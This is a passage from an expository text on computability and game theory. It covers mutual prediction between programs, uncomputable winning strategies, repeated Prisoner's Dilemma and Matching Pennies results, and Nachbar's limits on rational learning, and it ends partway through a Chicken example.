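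Rubinstein distinguishes rationality in choosing an action from rationality in choosing a program. When the two copies cooperate, each action is a mistake, since defecting against a cooperator would earn 5. Choosing the program is still rational, because a player who insists on optimal actions submits the program that always defects and gets 1 instead of 3. The distinction only makes sense if players commit to a program and the counterpart can read it, which is what writing the program on the forehead means.

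Cubitt and Sugden give up a different part of the ideal, the requirement that a player's reasoning always reach a verdict. They model the steps by which players reason from a shared standard of rationality. This reasoning may establish that a strategy is permissible, that it is impermissible, or neither. They prove that common knowledge of rationality, in this form, is consistent for every game and every coherent standard of rational choice. Matching Pennies seems to be a natural case where the reasoning would establish neither, since nothing in the game determines which beliefs a player should hold. A player must still choose a strategy, but failing to deduce which one no longer makes it irrational.

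Rubinstein doubts that the lack of a perfect program matters much for the study of bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits, such as how much time a player has, how large its program can be, and what it can compute and observe.

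## Can the agent with more computing power predict the other?

An agent with enough computing time can predict one with less by running the other's program to the end. Suppose two deterministic programs play Matching Pennies, and each can read the other's code. The mismatcher always stops within 1,000 steps. The matcher has 20,000 steps and needs ten of them to simulate one step of another program. It can therefore run the mismatcher in at most 10,000 steps, copy the result and win. If the mismatcher tried to simulate the matcher, it would run out of steps before it got an answer and have to play a default such as heads. The same would happen in the matcher's simulation, so the matcher would play heads too.

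Only the agent with more computing power can predict the other by running its program. Suppose A takes *a* steps in total and B takes *b*. If A runs B's program to the end before acting, *a* must be greater than *b*. If B does the same with A's program, *b* must be greater than *a*. These can't both be true, however many steps the agents can take.

A can sometimes predict B by reasoning about B's code instead of running it, but such shortcuts don't exist for every program. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which says roughly that programs with somewhat more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. The proof uses a contrarian program D, which runs any program Q it receives on Q's own code, up to a time limit, and returns the opposite of Q's answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can match D on every input,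 yet D needs only the time limit plus the overhead of simulating Q.

So an agent can be sure of predicting every agent with a sufficiently smaller computing budget, but not every agent with a somewhat larger one. As with Legg's limit on complexity, two agents can't both have this guarantee about each other.

The slower agent can protect itself by choosing at random, as in the mixed equilibrium, because a simulation then reveals only the odds of each choice. This protection can fail if randomizing carries a larger penalty than a fixed choice, as *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows with rock-paper-scissors. The paper subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for using a deterministic program and 2 for using one that randomizes. Whatever the other player does, some fixed choice earns at least as much as randomizing before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player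 randomizes in equilibrium. But rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so this version has no equilibrium.

### A person determined to defy prediction

Philosophers have debated whether a person could always escape prediction. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that nobody can rationally predict someone who is determined to prove predictions wrong, even if nothing happens by chance. He imagined a chooser with at least two options who values surprising the predictor more than the difference in value between the best and worst options. For example, if the options are worth 10 and 7, surprise must be worth more than 3. The chooser also has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies about the choice.

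Suppose the information implies that the chooser will take option 1. The chooser works this out and takes something else, so the information implied something false. Accurate information therefore can't imply any particular choice. Scriven thought one might still explain the choice afterwards, so he concluded that a world can follow exact laws without being predictable. He also applied the argument to computers, since a programmer can easily program one to try to defy predictions.

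In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven had tacitly assumed that some pair of time limits would let both the predictor and the chooser finish their calculations. The chooser needs enough time to duplicate the predictor's calculation, and the predictor needs enough time to finish, because otherwise its failure shows only that it needed a better computer. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe the assumption, and they took the fact that it led to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. If both agents work by simulation, the step counts above show that the assumption is false.

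Without this assumption, the result depends on which agent has more time to compute. If only the predictor finishes its computation, the chooser never learns which choice to avoid, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

Lewis and Richardson conceded that for every possible predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. But they denied what Scriven wanted to prove, that there is a single chooser whom no predictor could predict. They also considered a chooser with no limit on calculation, who can delay choosing until it has duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. They agreed that nobody could predict such a chooser. But if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and the two would then calculate forever unless both could finish. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in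 principle.

Koppl and Rosser's third argument about Holmes and Moriarty also concerns time. Even when a prediction is computable, the calculation may finish only after the event it was supposed to predict. If Moriarty's train has passed Canterbury by the time he works out that Holmes will get off there, his prediction is correct but too late to use.

### When the prediction leaks

Lewis and Richardson's reply works only if the chooser has to calculate the prediction. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a device with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. The device needs almost no computing power, yet even a predictor with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the past cannot enter a correct prediction. Dorst notes that a predictor outside the universe could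 predict everything the device does, because its prediction would not be an event in the universe and so could not reach the device. An agent with more computing power therefore also has to keep its prediction from the other agent until the other agent has acted.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an experiment that defies any given deterministic predictor with a known time limit. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on the experiment's own description, then sets the equipment to produce the opposite result. The controller can act once the predictor's time limit plus a fixed overhead has passed, and the whole experiment is efficient if the predictor is.

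In one proposed version, the result is which of two detectors registers a photon, but the contradiction comes from the self-reference and not from quantum physics. An engineer can avoid it by blocking any path through the predictor from the experiment's description to a part that can affect the current run. The description can still be used to set up later runs. This restriction makes it possible again to guarantee correct prediction, but the machine can no longer adjust itself during a run by analysing its own description.

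### A limit that does not depend on computing power

Arguments based on time budgets don't settle whether two agents with unlimited computation could predict each other. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved an impossibility result for mutual inference that makes no assumption about how the predictors work. He starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in some history.

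The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a setup with which it correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every history containing that setup. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if, for every pairing of a setup of one with a setup of the other, some history contains both. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

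He illustrates it with a grid whose cells each contain a purple particle and a yellow one, each with its spin up or down. The purple device's setup selects a row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with up meaning yes. The yellow device's setup selects a column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. To reliably answer "does yellow point up?", the purple device needs a row where the two spins match in every cell, and to answer "does yellow point down?" it needs a row where they are opposite in every cell. The yellow device likewise needs a matching column and an opposite column. But the purple device's matching row crosses the yellow device's opposite column at a cell where the spins would have to be both matching and opposite.

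The argument doesn't depend on limits to computing power, so it also applies to devices that can solve the halting problem. It holds in a finite universe and even for answers given after the event, so extra time doesn't help. The theorem still allows inference in one direction. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that in a set of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

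Without distinguishability, two devices can sometimes infer each other. Suppose a shared switch always gives them the same setup. If one position guarantees that their answers match and the other guarantees that they differ, each device infers the other. Wolpert also considers a stronger kind of inference, in which a device can force any setup on the other and still answer correctly about the other's conclusion. He proves that no two devices can do this to each other, even if they are not distinguishable.

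Wolpert's theorem concerns the devices' answers, not any separate actions. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always choose the same action, both cooperating in some histories and both defecting in others. Each could correctly answer both "does the other cooperate?" and "does the other defect?", whichever question the other was answering. They would predict each other's actions without violating the theorem, although they could not both infer each other's answers. The theorem rules out mutual prediction of actions when the actions are the devices' answers. This is similar to Matching Pennies, where one player plays the action it predicts and the other plays the opposite.

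### Better computers in repeated games

In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang studied how much more computing power a player needs in a repeated game to do as well as possible against a limited opponent whose code it can't read. The game never ends, and the payoff is the long-run average per round.

The simplest opponents are finite automata, programs with a fixed number of memory states. In Matching Pennies, a player can learn to beat any such automaton. It uses its losses to refine its model of the automaton until it finds a cycle of moves that wins every round. The number of rounds and the computing time needed both grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. But an automaton that tosses coins can leave the player with no best strategy. Against one such automaton, the player does well to play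 tails for k rounds and then heads forever, which gives an expected payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Switching later always gives a higher payoff, but never switching gives −1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is much harder, because the counterpart can reward or punish earlier moves. Against the grim strategy, which defects forever after a single defection, a player could ruin its long-run payoff before learning how the counterpart responds. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a grace period and compare a strategy only with others that make the same opening moves. By this standard, a single computable strategy eventually does as well as possible against every finite automaton.

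A player with more computing power than its opponent may still need an exponential number of rounds to learn to predict it. One type of automaton works like a combination lock. It defects until the player enters a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and mutual defection earns 1. An automaton with 31 states can have a secret sequence of 30 moves, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, possibilities. For any strategy, some sequence keeps the player from earning more than 1 in any of the first billion or so rounds. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the player lacks information about the sequence, which it could find immediately if it could read the automaton's code.

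The contrast is even greater when the counterpart can use any strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the number of rounds played. In Matching Pennies, a single computable strategy can still beat every one of these. The player goes through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, assumes that its counterpart is using the first, and moves to the next whenever it loses. Eventually it reaches the right one and wins every round from then on. The player needs more than polynomial time to do this, since otherwise a polynomial-time counterpart could run the player's program and play the opposite.

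For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time counterpart against which no computable strategy is good enough. The counterpart checks whether any program would have produced the player's past moves. It is too slow to simulate every program at once, so it spreads the checks over later phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase, it tests whether a given program would have produced the player's move in a given earlier round after exactly a given number of steps. If so, it defects for the whole phase, and otherwise it cooperates. Any player that is a program triggers this defection infinitely often. Each time, the player earns at most 1 per round for a phase that makes up about half the game so far, which brings its average down to 2.5 or less.

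A player could avoid every punishment and average 4 by defecting in nearly all rounds and using the remaining rounds to differ from what the program being tested would have done. Such a player would differ from every program in at least one round, so no program can play this way.

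## Can a game with computable rules have no computable best play?

In 1957 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a three-move game in which one player can always win, although no program can play the winning strategy. Suppes (1958) outlines the proof in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*.

Player I chooses a whole number i. Player II sees i and chooses a whole number j. Player I then sees j and chooses a whole number k. A fixed program computes a function g, and player I wins if g(k) = i + j. Otherwise player II wins. A computer can determine the winner by computing g(k) and comparing it with i + j.

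Let G be the set of all values that g takes. Player II wins by choosing j so that i + j lies outside G, because then no k gives g(k) = i + j. If infinitely many numbers lie outside G, such a j exists for every i. Rabin made G a "simple" set, which means that infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but any program that lists infinitely many different numbers lists at least one member of G.

The logician Emil Post showed in 1944 how to construct such sets. One version numbers all programs that print whole numbers and runs them in parallel. The first time program e prints a number greater than 100e, that number goes into G. A program that prints infinitely many different numbers must eventually print one that large, so its list includes a member of G. Most numbers stay out of G, because a number up to 100n can enter only through a program numbered below n, so at most n of the numbers from 0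 to 100n belong to G.

Suppose that some program f gives player II a winning reply f(i) to every i. Then i + f(i) is always outside G. Another program could print 0 + f(0), 1 + f(1), 2 + f(2) and so on. Since i + f(i) is at least i, this list would contain infinitely many different numbers, all outside G. No program can print such a list, so f does not exist.

No single program gives Player II a winning reply to every i. For any particular i, though, a winning reply exists, and a trivial program prints it. A program could even store the winning replies to the first million values of i.

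Rabin showed that player I can find a way to win if the players repeat the game and player II always uses the same computable strategy f. Player I can try every pair (i, k) in turn, one per game. Since f is not a winning strategy, i + f(i) belongs to G for some i, so some pair wins. Once player I finds such a pair, player I can repeat it forever without ever seeing player II's code.

Player II does much better if it can toss coins. With the set G above, player II can pick j at random between 0 and 1,000(i + 1). At most about 1% of these numbers lead to a member of G, so player II wins at least 98% of the time whatever i is. In this version of the game, a program that uses randomness can win with high probability, but no program can guarantee a win.

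### How far from computable can a winning strategy be?

Player II could play perfectly with a device that solved the halting problem, because it could determine whether a number ever appears among the values of g. Longer games can require a more powerful device. *Complexity of Winning Strategies* (Blass, 1972) studies games in which two players take turns choosing numbers forever. If the rules are computable, some winning strategy always lies in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, a long series of levels of uncomputability that starts with problems like the halting problem. But no single level is high enough for all such games.

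A game's best line of play may also be easy to compute even though the full strategy behind it is uncomputable. Tashiro (1997) constructs a two-move example in *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*. Backward induction solves a two-move game by finding the second player's best reply to every possible opening, then choosing the opening that does best for the first player given those replies.

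In Tashiro's game, both players want low costs. The first player chooses a number x, which also identifies a program. The second player sees x and chooses y. If y encodes a complete record of program x halting on input x, the second player's cost is x. Otherwise it is x + y + 1. The best reply is therefore such a record if one exists, and 0 otherwise. If a program could compute the best reply to every x, another program could solve the halting problem by checking whether each reply was a valid record.

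Yet the first player can choose 0. The numbering makes program 0 one that never halts, so the second player replies with 0 and each has a cost of 1, the lowest the first player can get anywhere in the game. No program can compute the second player's best replies to all the other openings. Tashiro proves that a program can decide whether any given pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. This is easier because each action only has to be best against the other action in the pair, not as part of a plan for every opening.

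### One opponent that no program can answer perfectly

For each position in Rabin's and Tashiro's games, some program gives the right reply. Repeated games allow a worse failure, in which a best response to one fixed opponent exists but no program can play it.

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, started from research on finite automata. Every finite automaton has a best response that another automaton can play. There may be no automaton that can work out what that response is, but a Turing machine always can. Nachbar and Zame asked whether Turing machines can also find and play best responses to each other. They proved that in many discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some Turing machine strategies have no best response that any Turing machine can play.

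In a discounted game, each round counts for a fixed fraction of the round before, called the discount factor. An example with a discount factor of 1/2 shows how such a game can have no computable best play. The other player sets a series of tests, one for each program n. To pass, the player should cooperate if program n halts on input n and prints 0, and defect if it halts and prints anything else. If it never halts, either answer is acceptable.

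Each test takes two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. The counterpart cooperates, and the player answers by cooperating or defecting.
2. The counterpart repeats the player's answer, and the player is free to do anything.

Between tests, the counterpart goes back to the programs it has already asked about and runs them for more and more steps. If it finds that an earlier answer was wrong, it defects forever. It runs only finitely many steps before each move, so its strategy is computable.

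The player should defect in step 2, because nothing later depends on it. Cooperating in step 1 then earns 3, followed by 5 at half weight, for a total of 5.5. Defecting in step 1 earns 5, followed by 1 at half weight, which is also 5.5. The two answers are worth the same, so the player loses nothing by giving the correct one. Once the counterpart has discovered a mistake, each pair of rounds is worth at most 1.5. This lowers the player's total however late the discovery comes. A best response must therefore answer correctly about every program that halts.

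No program can do this. Suppose one could. Let S be a program that takes n, simulates the game up to test n, and prints 1 if the player cooperates on that test and 0 if it defects. S has some number s. If S prints 0 on input s, the correct answer to test s is to cooperate, so S should have printed 1. If S prints 1, the correct answer is to defect, so S should have printed 0. This is the same argument as with the contrarian program, except that here the counterpart never sees the player's code.

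Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, explain that Nachbar and Zame's proof also relies on two groups of programs that no algorithm can reliably tell apart. Nachbar and Zame's strategies also form an equilibrium after every possible history of play.

### Payoffs without discounting

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already studied the game when only the long-run average payoff matters. Fortnow and Whang report that she constructed two computable strategies, one that has no best response at all and another that has a best response but no computable one.

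Against one strategy that Dargaj and Simonsen use, no best response exists, computable or not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart using this strategy defects until the player first defects, in some round t. After that, it defects in every round whose number is a multiple of t + 1 and cooperates otherwise. A player who always defects from round t onward averages (5t + 1)/(t + 1). This average rises with t, from 4.6 when t is 9 to 4.96 when t is 99, so a longer wait is always better, but a player who waits forever gets 0. A program can still get as close to 5 as its designer likes.

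Tests about halting programs limit computable players much more severely in undiscounted games. Suppose the counterpart tests the player only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and cooperates in every round until it discovers a wrong answer, after which it defects forever. The first million rounds contain only 19 tests, and tests keep getting rarer, so they don't affect the long-run average. A player with all the right answers can defect in the other rounds and average 5. Every program eventually gives an answer that the counterpart discovers to be wrong, and earns at most 1 per round from then on. Its long-run average is therefore at most 1, so no program can play even approximately optimally.

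One could object that this counterpart punishes a mistake forever. If early mistakes were excused, a program that defected after the punishment began would count as optimal, because it could no longer earn more by doing anything else. Fortnow and Whang's counterpart avoids this problem by returning to cooperation after each punishment, so a program can always earn more by avoiding the next one.

Dargaj and Simonsen work out which undiscounted games have computable strategies with no computable best response. For such a strategy to exist, the player needs at least two actions, and the counterpart needs an action that keeps the player below the highest payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection limits the player to 1 instead of 5. In Matching Pennies, the counterpart has no such action because the player has a winning reply to every move. The player can therefore run any computable,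 deterministic strategy one round ahead and play the winning move. A program can check whether a game meets these conditions by scanning its payoff table once.

The counterpart's tests need not go against its own interests, either. Dargaj and Simonsen show how to add tests to an equilibrium in which the player earns more than the counterpart could limit it to. For example, two players might cooperate in every round except the rare test rounds, and each might be ready to punish the other for departing from the plan. Both average a payoff of 3, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The player's strategy can't be computable in this equilibrium, even though the counterpart's is.

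### Cutting off the distant future

When payoffs are discounted, a program that knows its opponent's computable strategy can come as close as desired to a best response. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a player can earn at most 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 in total. Payoffs after the first T rounds contribute at most 50 × 0.9ᵀ, which for T = 44 is about 0.48, less than 1% of the maximum.

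The program can therefore plan the first 44 rounds and play anything after that. Because the counterpart is deterministic, each sequence of the player's own moves determines the course of play. There are 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, sequences. The program runs the counterpart against each, adds up the discounted payoffs, and uses the sequence with the highest total. No strategy earns more than this plan in the first 44 rounds, and none can gain more than 0.48 over it later. The plan is therefore an ε-best response for ε = 0.5, meaning that it earns within 0.5 of the most possible.

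The number of rounds needed depends on the discount factor and on the acceptable loss as a share of the maximum total.

| Discount factor | Rounds for a loss below 1% | Rounds for a loss below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |

The same method works against the testing counterpart with a discount factor of 1/2. To plan seven rounds, the player only has to run the counterpart for seven rounds, during which the counterpart runs the programs in question for only a few steps. The player may give wrong answers about programs that take longer to halt, but the punishment comes too late to reduce its discounted payoff much. If only the long-run average payoff matters, planning a finite number of opening rounds doesn't work, because those rounds have no effect on the average.

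One program can carry out this calculation for any computable strategy, given code for that strategy that always halts. This doesn't contradict the result that no program can predict all its opponents, because a repeated-game strategy depends only on past moves and can't use the player's code to do the opposite of what the player predicts. If both players tried to calculate this way, each would need the other's finished strategy before choosing its own.

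Nachbar extends the method to a player that is unsure of its counterpart's strategy. If a program can list the possible strategies and their probabilities, the player can calculate an approximate best response to the mixture. It can stay close to optimal by updating the probabilities and planning again after each round. But no program can list all the computable strategies without including programs that sometimes fail to halt, so a player that gives every computable strategy some probability can't use this method. This obstacle matters for Nachbar's theorem about learning.

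### Ties in one-shot games

Exact best play can be uncomputable even in a single-round game with finitely many actions, if the payoffs are arbitrary real numbers. In *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, Prasad (2009) studied games whose payoffs a program can calculate to any precision. Each such game has an equilibrium in computable strategies, but no single algorithm can find one for all of them.

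The difficulty arises even when a single agent chooses between two actions. Suppose action a has payoff 0 and action b has payoff r, where r depends on some program n. If program n halts on input n after s steps, r is 2⁻ˢ when it prints 0 and −2⁻ˢ when it prints anything else. If it never halts, r is 0. Running program n for 20 steps gives r to within about one millionth, and more steps give more precision. But an algorithm that always picked a best action would choose b for every program that prints 0 and a for every program that prints something else, so it would pass all the tests in the repeated game above, which no algorithm can do.

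In each of these games, "always choose a" or "always choose b" is a best strategy, so some best strategy is always simple. An agent given r to within a millionth would lose at most about a millionth by picking whichever action looks better, but it can't always tell whether a tiny difference is exactly zero.

Prasad also proves that a player's best-response function may be uncomputable even in a game whose equilibrium is computable. In Matching Pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. But if the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/2 + r/4, the matcher's best response depends on whether r is positive or negative. Choosing correctly for every program n would again require an algorithm that can't exist. Prasad shows that approximate equilibria and approximate best responses are computable. The same problem with ties arises in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for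 Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which resolves it by giving the players a shared oracle.

Finding any equilibrium is also a different task from finding one with a particular outcome. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an energy game has a Nash equilibrium whose payoffs stay within given limits. In an energy game, players move around a graph, gain or lose energy at each step, and try not to run out. The proof turns any program for a simple type of computer into an energy game, and the program halts exactly when that game has an equilibrium in which a certain player loses. If an energy game has a suitable equilibrium, a program can eventually confirm it, but if there is none, the search may never end. For games with discounted payoffs, the same work shows that a program can confirm when no suitable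 equilibrium exists.

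## Can players learn to predict each other and still play optimally?

In a discounted game, a player with a program for its counterpart's strategy can calculate a nearly optimal reply, but otherwise it has to learn from past play. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that both players can learn successfully at the same time. Each player's belief is a probability distribution over the counterpart's strategies, and every observed move shifts probability towards the strategies that made it likely.

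The theorem holds if each belief has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the counterpart really uses. Suppose this probability is 1/1000 and the counterpart doesn't randomize. The belief then gives the counterpart's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1000, no matter how long the game lasts. Each time the player gives the actual next move a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence falls by at least half. Ten such rounds would bring it to 1/1024 or less, so the player can make at most nine forecasts this bad. Similarly, it can give the actual move a probability of 99% or less in at most 687 rounds. If the counterpart randomizes, the player learns the odds of each move instead.

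Players who forecast each other almost correctly and respond optimally end up playing almost as they would in an equilibrium, though their strategies may differ from equilibrium strategies in situations that never arise. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperate unconditionally, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each believes there is a 99% chance that the other is playing grim and a 1% chance that the other cooperates unconditionally. Cooperating forever is worth 30. Defecting forever is worth 14 against grim and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, or 14.36 on average, so both keep cooperating and never learn that they could have had 50. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, but they produce the same moves as two grim players, who are in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed that such players can always be replaced in a similar way by players who are in equilibrium.

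*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this outcome a subjective equilibrium, because each player responds well to what it believes. The result is also approximate, and Levy (2014) shows in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play can stay far from the play of every exact equilibrium.

### Where could such beliefs come from?

Two players who are certain of each other's true strategies from the start satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but they have nothing left to learn. A theory of learning must explain why the players' beliefs would have a grain of truth before they have coordinated. No belief lets a player learn to predict every counterpart, because for any belief, some counterpart always does the opposite of what the player forecasts. A player therefore can't guarantee a grain of truth by being cautious and trying to rule nothing out.

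Nachbar therefore asked whether a player could consider a broad but limited set of strategies that happens to include what its counterpart does. He calls the strategies in this set conventional. They might be the ones that remember only the last few rounds, for example. Players may use other strategies, but they choose a conventional one if it is a best response. Learning then leads to equilibrium if two conditions hold:

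- **Conventional Prediction:** whenever both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict the path of play.
- **Conventional Optimization:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its belief.

Under these conditions, both players choose conventional strategies and learn to predict each other, so by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem their play comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Prediction alone is easy to arrange. If the conventional strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a player can learn to predict any of them by starting with a belief that gives each one some positive probability.

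### An example with three strategies

Nachbar's example is repeated Matching Pennies with three conventional strategies: toss a fair coin every round, always play heads, and always play tails. Each player gives all three some probability, so Conventional Prediction holds. For instance, a matcher who sees a long run of heads comes to expect more heads.

None of the three strategies uses this knowledge. Suppose the matcher starts with a probability of 1/3 on each and sees heads in the first round. That rules out "always tails" and raises the probability of "always heads" to 2/3. The chance of heads in the next round is now 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so playing heads earns 2/3 on average and tossing a coin earns 0. If the first move is tails, the matcher should play tails next. "Always heads" and "always tails" each give the wrong move in one of these cases, and tossing a coin does worse than the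 best move in both, so every best response lies outside the set.

The most obvious best response for the matcher is to copy the mismatcher's first move forever, and for the mismatcher it is to play the opposite of the matcher's first move forever. If both do this, the first round determines the rest of the game.

| First round (matcher, mismatcher) | Every later round | Who wins the later rounds |
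|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Mismatcher |
| Heads, tails | Tails, tails | Matcher |
| Tails, heads | Heads, heads | Matcher |
| Tails, tails | Tails, heads | Mismatcher |

In equilibrium, each of the four pairs of moves would come up about a quarter of the time. Here one pair repeats forever, and the loser doesn't learn from losing. The loser has seen its counterpart play one action once and the other ever since. Of the three strategies it considers possible, only the fair coin could have produced this. It becomes certain that it faces a coin, against which every move is equally good, so it has no reason to change. Its belief would also allow it to start tossing a coin itself, but doesn't require it to.

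The same thing can happen when the players want to match. Suppose both win 1 if their moves agree and lose 1 if they differ, and from the second round on, each repeats the other's first move. If one starts with heads and the other with tails, they never match, and each is convinced that the other is tossing a coin.

Forcing the players to use one of the three strategies wouldn't help. Each player prefers "always heads" or "always tails" to the coin unless its belief gives those two strategies exactly equal weight, so play is constant again. In the long run, the coin is a best response only for a player who gives the other two strategies zero probability.

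### Why a bigger set does not help

One could repair the example by making the fair coin the only conventional strategy. But that would build the equilibrium into the players' beliefs, when learning was supposed to explain it. To exclude such repairs, Nachbar requires the choice of conventional strategies to be neutral, which involves five conditions:

1. The choice doesn't depend on the game's payoffs.
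2. The same criteria apply to both players, and renaming the actions makes no difference.
3. If a strategy is conventional, so are its trivial variants, such as one that follows the same rule but plays tails wherever the original plays heads.
4. Giving a player more actions doesn't remove any of its conventional strategies.
5. For every conventional strategy that randomizes, there is a conventional one that doesn't, and that always picks an action the original might have picked.

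The three strategies in the example form a neutral set. The set of all strategies within any standard limit on complexity is also neutral, but the set containing only the fair coin is not.

Nachbar's theorem, published in 1997, applies to discounted games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other player does. If the players are impatient enough, no neutral set allows both of them to satisfy both Conventional Prediction and Conventional Optimization, whatever their beliefs. In some games, including Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, this is true however patient the players are.

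The proof is easiest to follow in Matching Pennies. If the matcher uses any conventional strategy *s* that doesn't randomize, the mismatcher, who sees the same history, can use a strategy *s′* that computes what *s* will play next and plays the opposite. *s′* is the same rule as *s* with the actions swapped, so neutrality makes it conventional too. Conventional Prediction then requires that a matcher using *s* could learn to predict *s′*. But a matcher who had learned this would expect *s* to lose every round from then on, so *s* is not a best response to the matcher's belief.

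For example, suppose the matcher's strategy *s* starts with heads and then copies the mismatcher's previous move, while the mismatcher's strategy *s′* starts with tails and then plays the opposite of its own previous move. The matcher plays heads, tails, heads, tails while the mismatcher plays tails, heads, tails, heads. Each strategy requires only one round of memory, and the pattern is easy to learn, but a matcher who learns it can't go on using *s*.

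The problem remains even if conventional strategies can randomize. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every non-randomizing strategy that picks only actions the randomizing one might pick. By the fifth condition, one of those is conventional, but as shown above, it can't be a best response. The theorem doesn't apply to the strategies in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) because they violate the fifth condition. Those strategies use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself.

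Patience matters because a player might correctly predict low payoffs for the next few rounds but accept them to get high payoffs later, which it wrongly expects. Impatient players don't do this. In Matching Pennies, even a patient player can't justify it. A player who responds optimally to its belief always expects to average at least 0 per round from then on, but the matcher comes to expect −1 per round for so long that no later payoffs could offset the loss.

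Adding more complicated strategies to the set only makes the best response more complicated. For instance, if each player believes that the other remembers at most *k* rounds, the best response needs a memory of more than *k* rounds. A player who knows which finite automaton it faces has a best response that another automaton can play, but a player who considers every automaton possible needs a strategy that can adapt to any of them. If the set includes every strategy, each player has a conventional best response, but no belief makes Conventional Prediction hold.

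### When the players are programs

Suppose the conventional strategies are all the computable strategies that don't randomize, which is the largest set that programs can carry out without randomizing. Each has a finite program, so they can be numbered, and some belief gives every one of them positive probability. This belief has a grain of truth whichever of these strategies the opponent uses. Nachbar proves that, in the games his theorem covers, a player with such a belief has no computable best response, and no computable ε-best response for small ε.

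The diagonal argument shows that no program can list all the computable strategies without including programs that sometimes fail to halt. A belief that covers every computable strategy is therefore not computable, and after some histories no program can update it correctly, even approximately.

Nachbar requires an ε-best response to stay within ε of the best possible payoff after every history that the player considers possible. This is stricter than the standard in the calculation that planned 44 rounds ahead, which judged a strategy only from the start of the game. A program could meet that earlier standard by storing a table of good moves for the first 44 rounds, since later losses would hardly matter, but it would have no sensible plan from round 45 onward. Without Nachbar's requirement, near-optimal players may still end up repeating one pair of moves forever, as in the example with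 three strategies.

Nachbar also considers players whose beliefs and calculations must both be computable. Such a player can always compute an ε-best response, but it has to rule out some of the programs its counterpart might use. For example, it might consider only finite automata. If the strategies that the players consider possible form a neutral set, at least one player will choose a program that the other has ruled out.

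If the set of strategies isn't neutral, limits on the players' computing ability could in principle help by excluding exactly the strategies that prevent them from both predicting each other and playing optimally. Nachbar calls this ironic, because rational learning would then work only for players who were not fully rational. But the strategies to exclude depend on the game, and he sees no reason why these limits would rule out the right ones.

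### The connection with Binmore

In Binmore's model, each player reads the other's program before a single game. Nachbar's players know nothing about each other's programs and may start with very inaccurate beliefs. Under Conventional Prediction, though, they become well informed as the game goes on, whichever conventional strategies they use. Nachbar compares finding a conventional best response under this condition to finding a program that responds optimally to every other program. In both cases, one of the possible opponents uses the player's own method to make that method fail.

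The solutions are similar too. Canning restored rationality in Binmore's setting by restricting which programs could play each other, and each restriction favoured some equilibria over others. Nachbar thinks departures from neutrality play the same role. They can make prediction and optimization compatible, but only by building some of the coordination into the players' beliefs before the first round.

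Nachbar shows that a seemingly reasonable principle leads to paradox in a version of the game of Chicken. A player following this principle thinks, "If this strategy is best for me, my counterpart might be using it too."

| | Counterpart plays X | Counterpart plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays X | 0, 0 | 10, 9 |
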